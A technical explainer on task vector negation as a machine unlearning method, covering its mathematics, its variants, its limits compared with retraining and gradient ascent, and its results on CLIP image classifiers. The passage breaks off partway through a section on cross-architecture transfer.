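# Task vector negation as a machine unlearning method and its measured shortfalls

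## What task vector negation is and what unlearning asks of it

Task vector negation is a method of machine unlearning, the branch of machine learning that tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. A developer trains a copy of the model a little further on the unwanted material, records how much each weight changed, and then shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

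Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that determine what output the network computes from an input. To train the model, the developer feeds in examples, measures how badly the model predicts each one (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly so that the loss falls. A long first run over broad data, called pre-training, produces a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter run that starts from those weights and uses a narrower dataset. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that fine-tuning usually shifts the weights only a little. Training mixes what each document contributed into weights that also carry everything else the model learned, so deleting the document from the training files leaves the model unchanged.

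### Why developers want data out of a model

One reason for unlearning is privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have personal data erased, for instance when they withdraw consent or when a company processed the data unlawfully. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of unlearning for language models, count it among the main reasons the field exists. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, add California's and Japan's privacy statutes. A second reason is copyright. The New York Times, for example, has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. A third reason is preventing misuse, where nobody is claiming a right to have data removed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from the worry that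 models can help users mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons. In that case the developer cares about what the model can do, regardless of which documents it learned from.

When an unlearning request concerns particular data, the correct response is to remove that data (the forget set) and retrain from scratch on the rest (the retain set). The resulting model, called the retrained reference model, has no influence from the forget set because it was never trained on it. Researchers use it as the standard for judging every shortcut applied to the full model, which was trained on both sets.

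Retraining is impractical because pre-training a large model is very expensive and erasure requests do not arrive in one batch. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning, gives the example of two people who ask for erasure 31 days apart. The developer has 30 days to honour each request, so the second cannot share a retraining run with the first. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a usable method must take time in proportion to the size of the forget set, not the whole corpus. In experiments, researchers typically introduce the forget set during fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat without that data. This gives them a reference model that a company with a real erasure request would not have.

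### The procedure

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task vectors in December 2022, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They added vectors together to give one model several skills, and combined them by analogy to help with tasks with little data. They negated vectors to make models forget, with goals such as stopping an image classifier from recognising faces. They also used negation to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce less toxic text.

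In the notation below, θ stands for all the weights of the model at once.

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the forget set in the ordinary way, so that it becomes better at exactly what the developer wants gone. Call its weights θ_ft.
2. Subtract the starting weights, one by one. The differences form the task vector, τ = θ_ft − θ, which has one entry for every weight in the network.
3. Choose a scaling coefficient λ, the number that sets how much of τ to subtract, by trying several values on validation data (examples kept out of the fine-tuning).
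4. Set the new weights: θ_new = θ − λτ.

If a weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.58 in the fine-tuned copy, its entry in τ is 0.08, and with λ = 0.5 its value in the edited model is 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46. The same calculation applies to every other weight. Geometrically, the edited model lies on the straight line that runs from the fine-tuned copy through the original model, at a point beyond the original. If moving toward the copy improves the model on the forget set, moving the opposite way is expected to make it worse there and leave its other performance unchanged, but the arithmetic guarantees neither result.

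Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keeping the largest one at which the model still had at least 95% of its original accuracy on a control task, meaning a task outside the scope of the edit. This rule doesn't compare the edited model with a retrained one, so the edited model can forget less or more than the retrained model would. Lee and colleagues subtract the whole vector (λ = 1) without a search. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give each weight its own coefficient, on the grounds that some weights matter more to the retain set than others.

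The vector and the model it edits must also share an architecture, and in all the original experiments they shared a pre-trained starting point too. The starting point matters because of a symmetry that Song and Zheng describe: reordering a network's hidden units, and adjusting the connections to match, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained separately may therefore do the same job with their units in different orders, and subtracting one's weights from the other's would pair unrelated numbers. A fine-tuned copy avoids this problem because it keeps the order it started with.

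### Which model the copy starts from

The original work fine-tuned a copy of a pre-trained model and then applied the edit to the pre-trained model itself. In unlearning, the model that is copied and the model that is edited can be separate models, and studies that report results for "task vectors" differ on whether they are.

Lee and colleagues start from the full model. They fine-tune it on the forget set until it overfits, which gives what they call a reinforced model, and subtract the difference:

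θ_new = θ_full − λ(θ_reinforced − θ_full)

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) uses the same recipe. Cai and colleagues instead fine-tune the original pre-trained model θ₀, from before it met either the forget set or the retain set, and carry the resulting vector over to the full model:

θ_new = θ_full − λ(θ_forget − θ₀)

They note that this departs from MUSE and say that they want a purer vector. Rezaei and colleagues do much the same with any checkpoint (a stored snapshot of the weights during training) from before the model trained on the forget set. They hypothesize that a vector computed from the full model mixes the signal of the forget set with what the model has already absorbed.

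One formula measures how training on the forget set changes a model that has not seen it, and the other measures how further training on that set changes a model that has. The further training may teach the model very little. Ilharco and colleagues warned that negation is harder when a model already strongly exhibits the unwanted behaviour, and they suspected that small gains in fine-tuning leave the vector with a less clear direction. This applies to a full model that has memorised its forget set. The first formula requires an earlier checkpoint, which developers usually keep but outsiders can use only if the developers publish it. The starting point can change the outcome considerably, so a results table row labelled only "task vector" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which version the researchers ran.

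### Negation with low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and many practitioners use a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. They freeze a weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the update. For an input x the layer then computes

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536.

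A LoRA adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, and flipping the sign of either A or B negates it. Flipping both changes nothing, because (−B)(−A) = BA. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines negation as reversing the sign of the adapter's contribution to the output, and does this by flipping B. The same reasoning applies to (IA)³, an adapter that multiplies a layer's activations by a trained vector l. Since l = 1 leaves the activations unchanged, the negated vector is 2 − l, not −l. Flipping a single factor has since become a standard definition of LoRA negation, and *LoRAGuard* (2025), a paper on watermarking adapters, repeats it.

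The safest choice of task vector for an adapter is the product BA, because doubling B and halving A leaves the update unchanged. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) works out the general case. This rescaling doesn't affect arithmetic on the products, but it does affect the result of adding several adapters factor by factor, because multiplying the sums creates cross terms between one adapter's B and another's A. The scaling coefficient needs similar care, since multiplying both factors by λ scales the update by λ².

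Ren and colleagues object that an adapter cannot truly erase anything because it leaves the base model frozen. This is true of an adapter kept as a separate module, since detaching it restores the original model. The objection is much weaker if the developer merges the update into the weights and releases only W₀ − λBA, which is an ordinary low-rank weight edit.

### Gradient ascent, the usual comparison

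Gradient ascent, the main alternative to task vector negation, trains the full model on the forget set with the sign of the loss reversed, so that each step makes the forget set less probable. The loss on a piece of text to which the model gives probability p is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The procedure therefore has no natural stopping point, and the result depends heavily on when the developer stops it. A common remedy, which requires a retain set, adds a second term that keeps the ordinary loss on that set low.

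Negation trains a copy of the model only in the ordinary way, by lowering the loss, and then takes a single step of a chosen length in the reverse direction. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task vector method converges, unlike gradient ascent, and presents this as a sign that it is less prone to destroying too much.

Much of the method's appeal was that the subtraction needs no retain set and almost no computation. A developer can try a dozen values of λ from one fine-tuning run, and the edited model is the same size as before, so it takes no extra computation to run. Ilharco and colleagues also pointed out that someone with a matching base model could get a vector from any of the thousands of fine-tuned models already online. However, somebody still has to train the copy for a new forget set, a step that *Unmerge* (2026),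 a recent variant, aims to avoid. Choosing λ by the 95% rule also takes some control data, though much less than a full retain set.

### Losing a topic and matching a model that never saw the data

"Unlearning" can refer to two different goals, which Rezaei and colleagues call concept-level and data-level unlearning. Concept-level unlearning aims to stop a model from producing anything about a topic, or to remove one of its abilities. Data-level unlearning aims to make the model behave as if certain documents had never been in its training data.

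The data-level and concept-level aims call for different results with the Harry Potter novels. A model that never read the books could still learn a lot about Hogwarts from encyclopaedia entries and fan sites. In MUSE, the novels are the forget set and articles from a fan wiki are the retain set, so a model that met the data-level aim perfectly would still answer many questions about the series correctly. Under the concept-level aim, those answers would be failures. For hazardous knowledge, the data-level aim can be too weak, since a developer could erase every trace of one virology textbook and leave the dangerous capability intact because other sources taught it too.

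The two aims also require different measures of success. If the goal is to remove a topic, a lower score on it is always better, provided that performance on control tasks is maintained. Ilharco and colleagues measured forgetting this way and did not compare the result with a retrained model. When unlearning is instead meant to match a model that never saw the data, the target is that model's score, high or low. Cai and colleagues accept even confidently false answers about forgotten people, since a model trained only on the retain set may also invent answers.

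An edit under-forgets if the unlearned model still shows more knowledge of the forget set than the retrained reference model does. It over-forgets if it destroys knowledge that should have stayed, or if it makes the model show less knowledge of the forget set than the reference does.

Over-forgetting is a fault because it leaves a model open to membership inference, which uses the model's outputs to infer whether an item was in its training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on, so an attacker can compare the loss on a suspect document with the loss on similar documents that were not in the training data. After under-forgetting, the suspect document's loss is still unusually low. After over-forgetting, it is abnormally high compared with the similar documents, which also reveals that the document was in the training data. In Lee and colleagues' example of a medical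 model, an outsider who can work out that a patient's record was once in the data can connect the patient with the disease, even if the model never repeats a word of the record.

### Suppression and removal

All these measures assess outputs, but a model may stop producing the forgotten material while its weights still hold most of what it would need to produce it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates methods that aim to eliminate the influence of training data on a model's parameters from methods that act on its outputs, and warns that treating them as interchangeable misleads people about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction based on a method's intention, and classify task vector negation as a removal method because it edits the weights directly. However, an edit intended to remove knowledge can leave it in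 the weights and block only the usual way the model retrieves it.

Deeb and Roger ask whether unlearning removes information from the weights or makes it harder to access, which suggests defining suppression and removal by the effort needed to recover the knowledge. Knowledge is suppressed if the model no longer shows it but someone can recover it with much less effort than teaching it anew would take. It is removed if recovering it takes as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. A relearning test estimates the difference by briefly training the unlearned model and measuring how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. The comparison needs a model that was never trained on the forget set, since any network can learn some facts quickly. Methods can also fall between suppression and removal, so the measured effort may place a method nearer to one without showing that it fully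 meets either definition.

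## Mathematical analysis of when subtraction can work

Negation assumes that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect, and calculus supports this for very small changes. Whether the assumption still holds over the many small changes of a fine-tuning run depends on the curvature of the loss and on how much the forget set overlaps with the rest of the model's knowledge.

### One step of fine-tuning

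Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient ∇L, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. With a learning rate η, one step on the forget set moves the model from θ to θ − η∇L(θ). The task vector and the edited model are therefore

τ = −η∇L(θ)

θ − λτ = θ + λη∇L(θ)

The second line is one step of gradient ascent with step size λη. *Model Merging* (2026) states the general result that if fine-tuning takes a single gradient step on the whole dataset, the task vector is exactly the negative gradient multiplied by the learning rate. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) derives the same identity and the error terms that appear from the second step onward.

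Both works deal with adding vectors, but the identity also matters for unlearning. Suppose a developer trains the full model by one such step from θ₀, using a loss summed over the examples. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the full model equals θ₀ plus a retain vector plus a forget vector. Computing the forget vector from θ₀ and subtracting it from the full model with λ = 1 leaves θ₀ plus the retain vector. This is the same model that one step of retraining from θ₀ without the forget data would produce, so negation fully achieves the data-level aim in this one case.

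### Why longer runs behave differently

From the second step on, curvature matters. Write g for the gradient at θ and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Ignoring terms in η³ and beyond, two steps give:

- descent, then subtraction with λ = 1: θ + 2ηg − η²Hg
- ascent: θ + 2ηg + η²Hg

The two results have the same gradient term, but their curvature terms have opposite signs. In a bowl-shaped loss, the gradient shrinks during descent and grows during ascent, so each descent step is shorter than the last and each ascent step is longer.

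The gap between subtraction and gradient ascent grows rapidly with the number of steps. If a single weight starts one unit from the value with the lowest loss, and each descent step removes 10% of the remaining distance, the weight moves 0.995 units in 50 steps. Subtracting that movement from the starting weight leaves it 1.995 units from the minimum. Fifty steps of ascent from the same starting point, each multiplying the distance by 1.1, leave it about 117 units away. After 500 steps, the task vector is still shorter than one unit, while ascent has moved the weight to about 5 × 10²⁰ units from the minimum.

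*DisTaC* (2025) gives the general form of this bound. Once fine-tuning has converged, the gradient at the new weights is zero. For a short task vector τ, this means g + Hτ ≈ 0, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian at the starting weights. g and H therefore determine τ, and further training steps don't change it. Language models are a slight exception because their loss, −log p, can keep falling without reaching a minimum. In the simplest case, the vector then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, while gradient ascent continues at a steady pace.

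Ilharco and colleagues ran their gradient ascent baseline with the same hyperparameters as ordinary fine-tuning. This is a natural choice, but it compares a task vector that has levelled off with an ascent run that has had just as many steps to diverge. Ascent with far fewer steps would look much more like negation.

The scaling coefficient λ can't compensate for the length of the fine-tuning run. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows that scaling a task vector is not equivalent to lowering the learning rate. Halving λ halves every term in the vector, whereas halving the learning rate halves the gradient part but cuts the leading curvature correction to a quarter, which changes the vector's direction as well as its length. The fine-tuning run fixes the vector's direction, and λ only sets how far to move along it. In practice, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found in *NegMerge* that forget-set accuracy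 after negation varied by up to 15 percentage points with the fine-tuning settings.

### A model with two weights

Subtraction can go wrong even when a network's output is linear in its weights. This can be shown by hand with a two-weight model whose output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training uses gradient descent on the squared error and starts from weights (0, 0). The forget example is the input (1, 1) with target 2, and the retain example is the input (1, 0) with target 1.

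The full model has to satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ = 1, so it ends at (1, 1). The retrained reference model is trained only on the retain example. Since that example's second input is 0, training never changes w₂, and the model ends at (1, 0). It outputs 1 on the forget input, so a successfully unlearned model should also output 1 there, not 0.

We now compute the task vector from the starting point. The forget example has two equal inputs, so both weights rise together until they sum to 2. The vector is (1, 1), and the edited model is (1 − λ, 1 − λ).

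| λ | Edited weights | Forget answer (target 1) | Retain answer (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | (0.95, 0.95) | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The row for λ = 0.05 roughly matches the rule that keeps 95% of control performance, and it forgets far too little. At λ = 0.5 the forget answer is exactly right, so an evaluator who looked only at the forget set would report a perfect match, but the retain answer is halved. At λ = 1 the edit destroys everything. No value of λ reaches (1, 0), because the two weights stay equal. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image classifiers, where the settings that preserved retain accuracy tended to forget poorly and vice versa.

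The failure comes from joint training. Training on each example separately from (0, 0) produces the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), which sum to (2, 1). If the full model were at (2, 1), subtracting (1, 1) would give the reference model exactly, as in the one-step case. But joint training stops at (1, 1), because the same one-unit increase in w₁ is enough for both examples. Subtracting the whole forget vector removes that shared increase. *Unmerge* likewise notes that joint fine-tuning is not additive.

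The displacement that would work is (0, 1), the forget vector with its component along the retain input removed. At least in this model, the forget set alone doesn't contain enough information to identify this edit, which is a drawback of not using a retain set.

Computing the vector from the full model fails differently. The full model already outputs 2 for the forget input, so the error and gradient are zero and fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged. The task vector is therefore (0, 0), and subtracting it has no effect for any λ. This may help explain why MUSE, which computes its vector from the full model, found so little forgetting with this method in parts of its benchmark.

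Subtraction works hardly any better when the fit is nearly perfect, which is more realistic because real models rarely fit their data perfectly. Suppose the full model's weights are (0.995, 0.995) and its answer is 1.99. Fine-tuning adds 0.005 to each weight, and subtracting that vector once lowers the answer to 1.98. Lowering it to 1 would take λ = 99, far outside the usual search range of 0 to 1, and would still halve the retain answer. Gradient ascent also starts slowly because it uses the same tiny gradient, but each step increases the error, which makes the next step larger.

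### Weight disentanglement

In the two-weight model, the vector for one example changes the answer to the other. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define the property that rules this out. Each task t has a set of inputs D_t, and the sets don't overlap. A model is weight-disentangled if, for any mix of task vectors with coefficients in some allowed range,

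f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_s τ_s) = f(x; θ₀ + α_t τ_t) when x is in D_t

f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_s τ_s) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

Each vector then affects only its own task's inputs. For negation, which uses a single vector with a negative coefficient, the definition requires every output outside the forget inputs to stay unchanged. But it doesn't guarantee forgetting because, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out, a disentangled model can perform well or badly on any given task.

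The disentanglement error measures departures from this ideal. For a pair of tasks, it is how often a prediction on one task changes when the other task's vector is also applied. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, the error was small near the pre-trained weights and grew once both vectors' coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the common experience that the best coefficient is usually below 1.

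Earlier researchers had suspected a simpler explanation, namely that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's output is practically a linear function of them:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

If this held exactly, adding and subtracting τ would have equal and opposite effects on every output. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the idea by inserting ordinary task vectors into the linear formula. Accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks was well below that of the actual network, so CLIP does not fine-tune in the linear regime.

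Yet the linear version was better at forgetting. On the smallest model, ordinary negation cut accuracy on the dataset to be forgotten from 48.4% to 24.0%, averaged over eight datasets. Using the same vectors in the linear formula cut it to 14.8%. Fine-tuning in the tangent space, which means fine-tuning the linear approximation, cut it to 10.9%. Accuracy on the control task, ImageNet, was between 60% and 61% in all three cases, compared with 63.4% before the edit. On the largest model, the corresponding forget accuracies were 18.0%, 12.1% and 7.9%.

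Linearity is not what makes an edit selective, though. The two-weight model is perfectly linear in its weights and it still fails. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, give the missing condition for linearised networks:

τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x of the other tasks

In the two-weight model ∇f is just the input, so the condition requires (1, 1) · (1, 0) to be zero, but it is 1. Enforcing the condition directly would require data from all the other tasks, which people who fine-tune separately don't have. Iurada and colleagues instead update only the weights to which the model's outputs are least sensitive. They found that pruning the least sensitive 10% of weights, chosen with data from one task, barely affected accuracy on the others, and concluded that the least sensitive weights are mostly the same ones across tasks.

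The source of disentanglement is less clear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated their addition experiments with randomly initialised networks. The smallest one averaged 48.5% on single tasks after fine-tuning, but adding the vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. They conclude that pre-training creates the property. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that the concept describes the ideal outcome but doesn't explain it. It proves a sufficient condition for disentanglement and shows that this condition also makes weight vectors orthogonal. The condition is intractable to enforce, so the paper's training method encourages orthogonality instead.

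For unlearning, the most restrictive part of the definition is the requirement that the tasks' inputs don't overlap. Photographs of cars and handwritten digits meet it easily, but two patients' records share a format and much of their vocabulary. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, no natural boundary separates it from the data the model should retain.

### Why overlapping inputs cause damage

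A more concrete account of interference comes from looking at a single linear layer, the basic building block of these networks. For one neuron in that layer, the gradient from a training example is an error signal multiplied by the input that the layer received. Every gradient step therefore adds some multiple of an input to the neuron's weights. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, use this to show that the neuron's part of the task vector is approximately a weighted sum of the layer's inputs during fine-tuning:

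τ ≈ Σ βₙxₙ

They wrote it for model merging, but the consequence for negation follows in one line. When a retain input x reaches the edited layer, the neuron's output changes by

−λ τ·x ≈ −λ Σ βₙ(xₙ·x)

If x is at right angles to all the forget inputs, the edit doesn't change the output for x. Otherwise it changes the output in proportion to the overlap, unless the terms cancel. In the two-weight model the overlap is 1. Forget and retain texts in a language model share grammar, common words and often a subject, so some overlap is likely in most layers. *Unmerge* builds on this result by penalising the part of its forget vector that acts on retain inputs.

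The approximation depends on the layer's inputs staying nearly constant during fine-tuning, but they drift because the earlier layers are changing too. Cheng and colleagues bound the error assuming a small learning rate, few steps and a network whose outputs can't change arbitrarily fast. At a constant learning rate, the bound grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. The recipe in MUSE, which fine-tunes until the model overfits, is a poor match for these assumptions.

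The CLIP measurements are also less reassuring than the paper suggests. It calls the inputs highly consistent because, in most layers, one minus the cosine between the inputs before and after fine-tuning is below 0.4, but a value of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. The span result is a good explanation of why interference occurs, but its precision in a particular layer needs to be measured.

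### Provable conditions for negation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* that negation succeeds under stated conditions, without treating the network as linear. Their model is a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much each part of the input counts. The model's weights start near zero.

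Each task is a two-way classification. An input is a collection of tokens, and each token is a pattern μ, its opposite −μ, or a neutral token that doesn't affect the label. The label depends on whether μ or −μ is more frequent. The dot product of two tasks' patterns, α = μ₁·μ₂, measures how the tasks are related. It is zero for irrelevant tasks, positive for aligned tasks and negative for contradictory ones.

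The edited model consists of the starting weights, plus the vector for the task to keep, minus λ times the vector for the task to forget. (Li and colleagues give λ the opposite sign.) Success means that the loss on the kept task stays small while the loss on the forgotten task stays above a fixed constant. They prove it in these cases:

- **Irrelevant tasks (α = 0).** Any λ ≥ 0 works, but the bound on the kept task's loss loosens in proportion to λ.
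- **Contradictory tasks (α < 0).** λ must lie between a small positive value and a limit of order 1/α².
- **Aligned tasks (α > 0).** The theorem covers only tasks that are not too closely aligned, and its permitted range runs from zero to a small amount of *adding* the forget vector. It contains no subtraction at all.

Li and colleagues checked the pattern with an image model that classified digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits red or green to control how closely two tasks agreed, then chose the coefficient that gave the widest accuracy gap between the tasks.

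| Relation | Amount subtracted | Accuracy on kept task | Accuracy on task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

An accuracy of 50.3% on a two-way choice is what guessing would give. At 5.0%, the model's answers still carry information about the correct ones, since reversing every answer would score 95%. This is probably because the kept task teaches the opposite colour rule. In the aligned case, the model scores 90.5% on a task whose vector it never received, because the kept task teaches nearly the same rule. Li and colleagues count this as poor unlearning, but it is the correct result by the data-level standard, since a model trained only on the kept task would score the same.

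The aligned case shows a wider limitation of the theorem, which is that the edited model never learned the task it is supposed to forget. For irrelevant tasks, λ = 0, meaning no subtraction, already satisfies the theorem. An unlearning request concerns a full model trained on both sets together, and the two-weight example shows that such a model need not be the sum of separately trained vectors. Ren and colleagues summarise the method as theoretically effective for irrelevant or contradictory tasks, which is a fair reading of the theorem but omits the assumptions that separate it from practice.

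Li and colleagues' language-model experiment is closer to a real unlearning request. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the first two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They computed a vector for the first novel from the original model and subtracted it in full. Rouge-L, which measures how much of a book's wording the model reproduces in order, fell by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, 35% for the second and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With Phi-3-small, which has 7 billion parameters, the drops were 56%, 52% and 21%. As the theory predicts, the damage was greater for the more closely related book, which lost almost as much as the target. Without a retrained reference model, the experiment can't show whether 37% was too little forgetting or too much.

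### What the theorems leave open about recovery

All of these results describe a model's outputs or loss immediately after the edit, not how easily the forgotten knowledge would come back. The subtraction is reversible, since anyone who has τ and λ can restore the full model by adding λτ to the edited weights. Someone with the forget set and the checkpoint from which the developer computed τ can calculate a close substitute for it.

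The linear theory can't represent the difference between suppression and removal that a relearning test is meant to detect. In a linearised network, ∇f(x; θ₀) never changes, so the effect of further training depends only on those fixed gradients and the model's current outputs. Two such models with the same outputs will relearn at the same speed, whatever their weights, so restoring knowledge to an edited model takes exactly as much training as teaching it for the first time to a reference model whose outputs match. In the two-weight example, the edited model at (0.5, 0.5) and the reference model at (1, 0) both output 1 for the forget input, and each step of relearning shrinks their errors by the same fraction.

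A deep network has no such guarantee. Its earlier layers can still compute features that encode the forgotten material, even if an edit disrupts the later steps that turn those features into an answer. A little training may then reconnect the features to the answer. CLIP's departure from linear behaviour suggests that results from the tangent space can't establish whether subtraction removes the material from ordinary networks.

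Li and colleagues analyze a nonlinear transformer, but in their proof a task counts as forgotten if either the attention weights or the following layer stops meeting the conditions for good performance, so the other part may remain intact. For a single step, negation is the same edit as gradient ascent, and Ren and colleagues observe that no theoretical framework guarantees that gradient ascent removes the influence of data from a large language model.

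## Experiments on image classifiers

The first evidence that subtracting a task vector can remove one ability and leave others in place came from image classifiers. Ilharco and colleagues used three sizes of CLIP, which classifies a photograph by choosing the candidate label whose representation is closest to that of the image. CLIP can therefore try to classify the images in a labelled dataset without any training on it, and its accuracy measures an ability it already has.

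### Removing an ability from CLIP

The eight target tasks covered car models, textures, traffic signs, scenes, handwritten digits, house numbers and two collections of satellite images. The control task was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. For each target, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of CLIP for 2,000 steps with the label representations frozen, so the task vector changed only the image side of the network. They then subtracted it, choosing λ by the 95% rule. These are the averages for the largest model, ViT-L/14:

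| Model | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| After negation | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| After subtracting a random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| After gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The most useful comparison is with the random vector, which had the same length as the task vector in every layer. It reduced ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but lowered target accuracy by only 4 points. The forgetting therefore depended on the task vector's direction, not only its length.

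The comparison with gradient ascent is weaker evidence for negation. The ascent run had no scaling coefficient λ, so its full effect went into the model. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues gave it one by moving the ascent model part of the way back toward the original, and the resulting trade-off between target and control accuracy was better than negation's. They recommend this variant for models that already strongly exhibit the unwanted behaviour. Negation's large lead in the main table therefore comes mostly from being able to choose how far to move the model.

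The average also hides a wide spread between tasks:

| Target task (ViT-L/14) | Before | After negation |
|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Cars (car models) | 77.8% | 32.0% |
| DTD (textures) | 55.4% | 26.7% |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 71.0% | 19.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 60.2% | 7.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.6% | 6.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50.6% | 6.5% |
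| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.4% | 2.7% |

The edited model kept some of its ability to tell digits apart, even though MNIST looks like the greatest success. A model without that ability would guess among ten labels and score about 10%. The edited model scored 2.7%, so its answers must still depend on which digit is in the picture.

Forgetting was weakest on SUN397, where the edited model still recognised half the scenes. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that scenes and cars are harder to forget because they resemble ImageNet's photographs, so lowering accuracy on them would also lower the control score. However, when they removed the overlapping classes from ImageNet, accuracy fell only to 48.1% on SUN397 and stayed at 32.0% on Cars. They also found that tasks with larger gains from fine-tuning tended to lose more from subtraction. This doesn't explain the difference between the two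 datasets either, since fine-tuning added 14 points on SUN397 and 15 on Cars, while subtraction removed 17.5 and 45.8.

The same relationship may explain why Ilharco and colleagues found negation less effective on photographs of about a thousand celebrities than on reading text in images. Fine-tuning on the faces had improved accuracy only slightly.

The experiment included no relearning test and no retrained reference model. A reference model would have been hard to define because there was no set of training records to delete. CLIP was trained on captioned images from the web, and the eight datasets only supplied examples of what it could already do. The results are good evidence that the model selectively lost an ability, to the extent that side effects show up on ImageNet.

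### How much the fine-tuning run matters

Kim and colleagues found a 15-point variation between fine-tuning settings, so a developer has to search over those settings as well as λ. With 10 to 30 fine-tuned copies and 20 values of λ for each, the developer has to evaluate 200 to 600 edited models.

Their method, NegMerge, uses all the copies instead of picking one:

1. Fine-tune several copies of the original model on the forget set, each with different settings, such as the learning rate or the way the images are randomly altered during training.
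2. Compute a task vector from each copy.
3. For each weight, compare the signs of its entries across all the vectors. If every sign agrees, keep the average of the entries. If even one differs, set the merged entry to zero.
4. Subtract the merged vector from the original model and search for λ once.

Suppose three copies changed one weight by +0.04, +0.01 and +0.07. The merged entry is 0.04. If they changed another weight by +0.05, +0.06 and −0.01, the merged entry is zero, although the average is positive. The reasoning is that a change with the same sign in every run probably comes from the forget set, while one whose sign varies probably comes from the settings.

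Only 5–10% of the weights change when all 30 vectors must agree in sign. If the signs were random, all 30 would agree for about two weights in a billion, so the agreeing entries must reflect something the runs have in common. That may not be the forget set, since the runs also share a starting point and much of their training procedure. Kim and colleagues tested the reverse rule, subtracting only the entries with conflicting signs. On the Cars dataset, this left forget accuracy at 40.2%, compared with 31.7% for a plain average of the vectors and 27.4% for the agreeing entries alone. ImageNet accuracy was about the same in all three cases, so the agreeing entries do contribute more to the forgetting.

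NegMerge improved modestly on the best single task vector. Averaged over the eight datasets, it lowered forget accuracy to 20.8% on the smallest model, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector, and to 17.3% on the largest, compared with 19.2%. The gap was smaller with fine-tuning in the tangent space, which forgets much more. There, NegMerge reached 8.0% on the smallest model and the best single vector 8.9%. The search over settings also gained little over the original recipe, which had reached 24.0%. NegMerge's practical advantage is that it needs 20 evaluations instead of hundreds, provided the developer would have trained all those copies anyway.

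Merging only a few vectors is not enough. On Cars, forget accuracy was 30.5% with five merged vectors and 26.6% with ten, and adding more made little difference.

### How far subtraction can go before it stops being selective

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) gives the most detailed recent measurements of the side effects of stronger forgetting. Its main method also uses negation and a coefficient λ, but it transfers a change between models with different architectures, whose weights cannot be matched up, rather than subtracting a task vector from the weights.

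They first fine-tune a source model on the task to be removed. Using a fixed set of images and label texts, they record how fine-tuning changed the similarity between each image and each text. The record is a table with one row per image and one column per text, so it has the same shape whichever model produced it. They then look for a matrix A that would reproduce this table in the target model by acting on its image representation f. Reversing the change gives

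f_new = f − λAf

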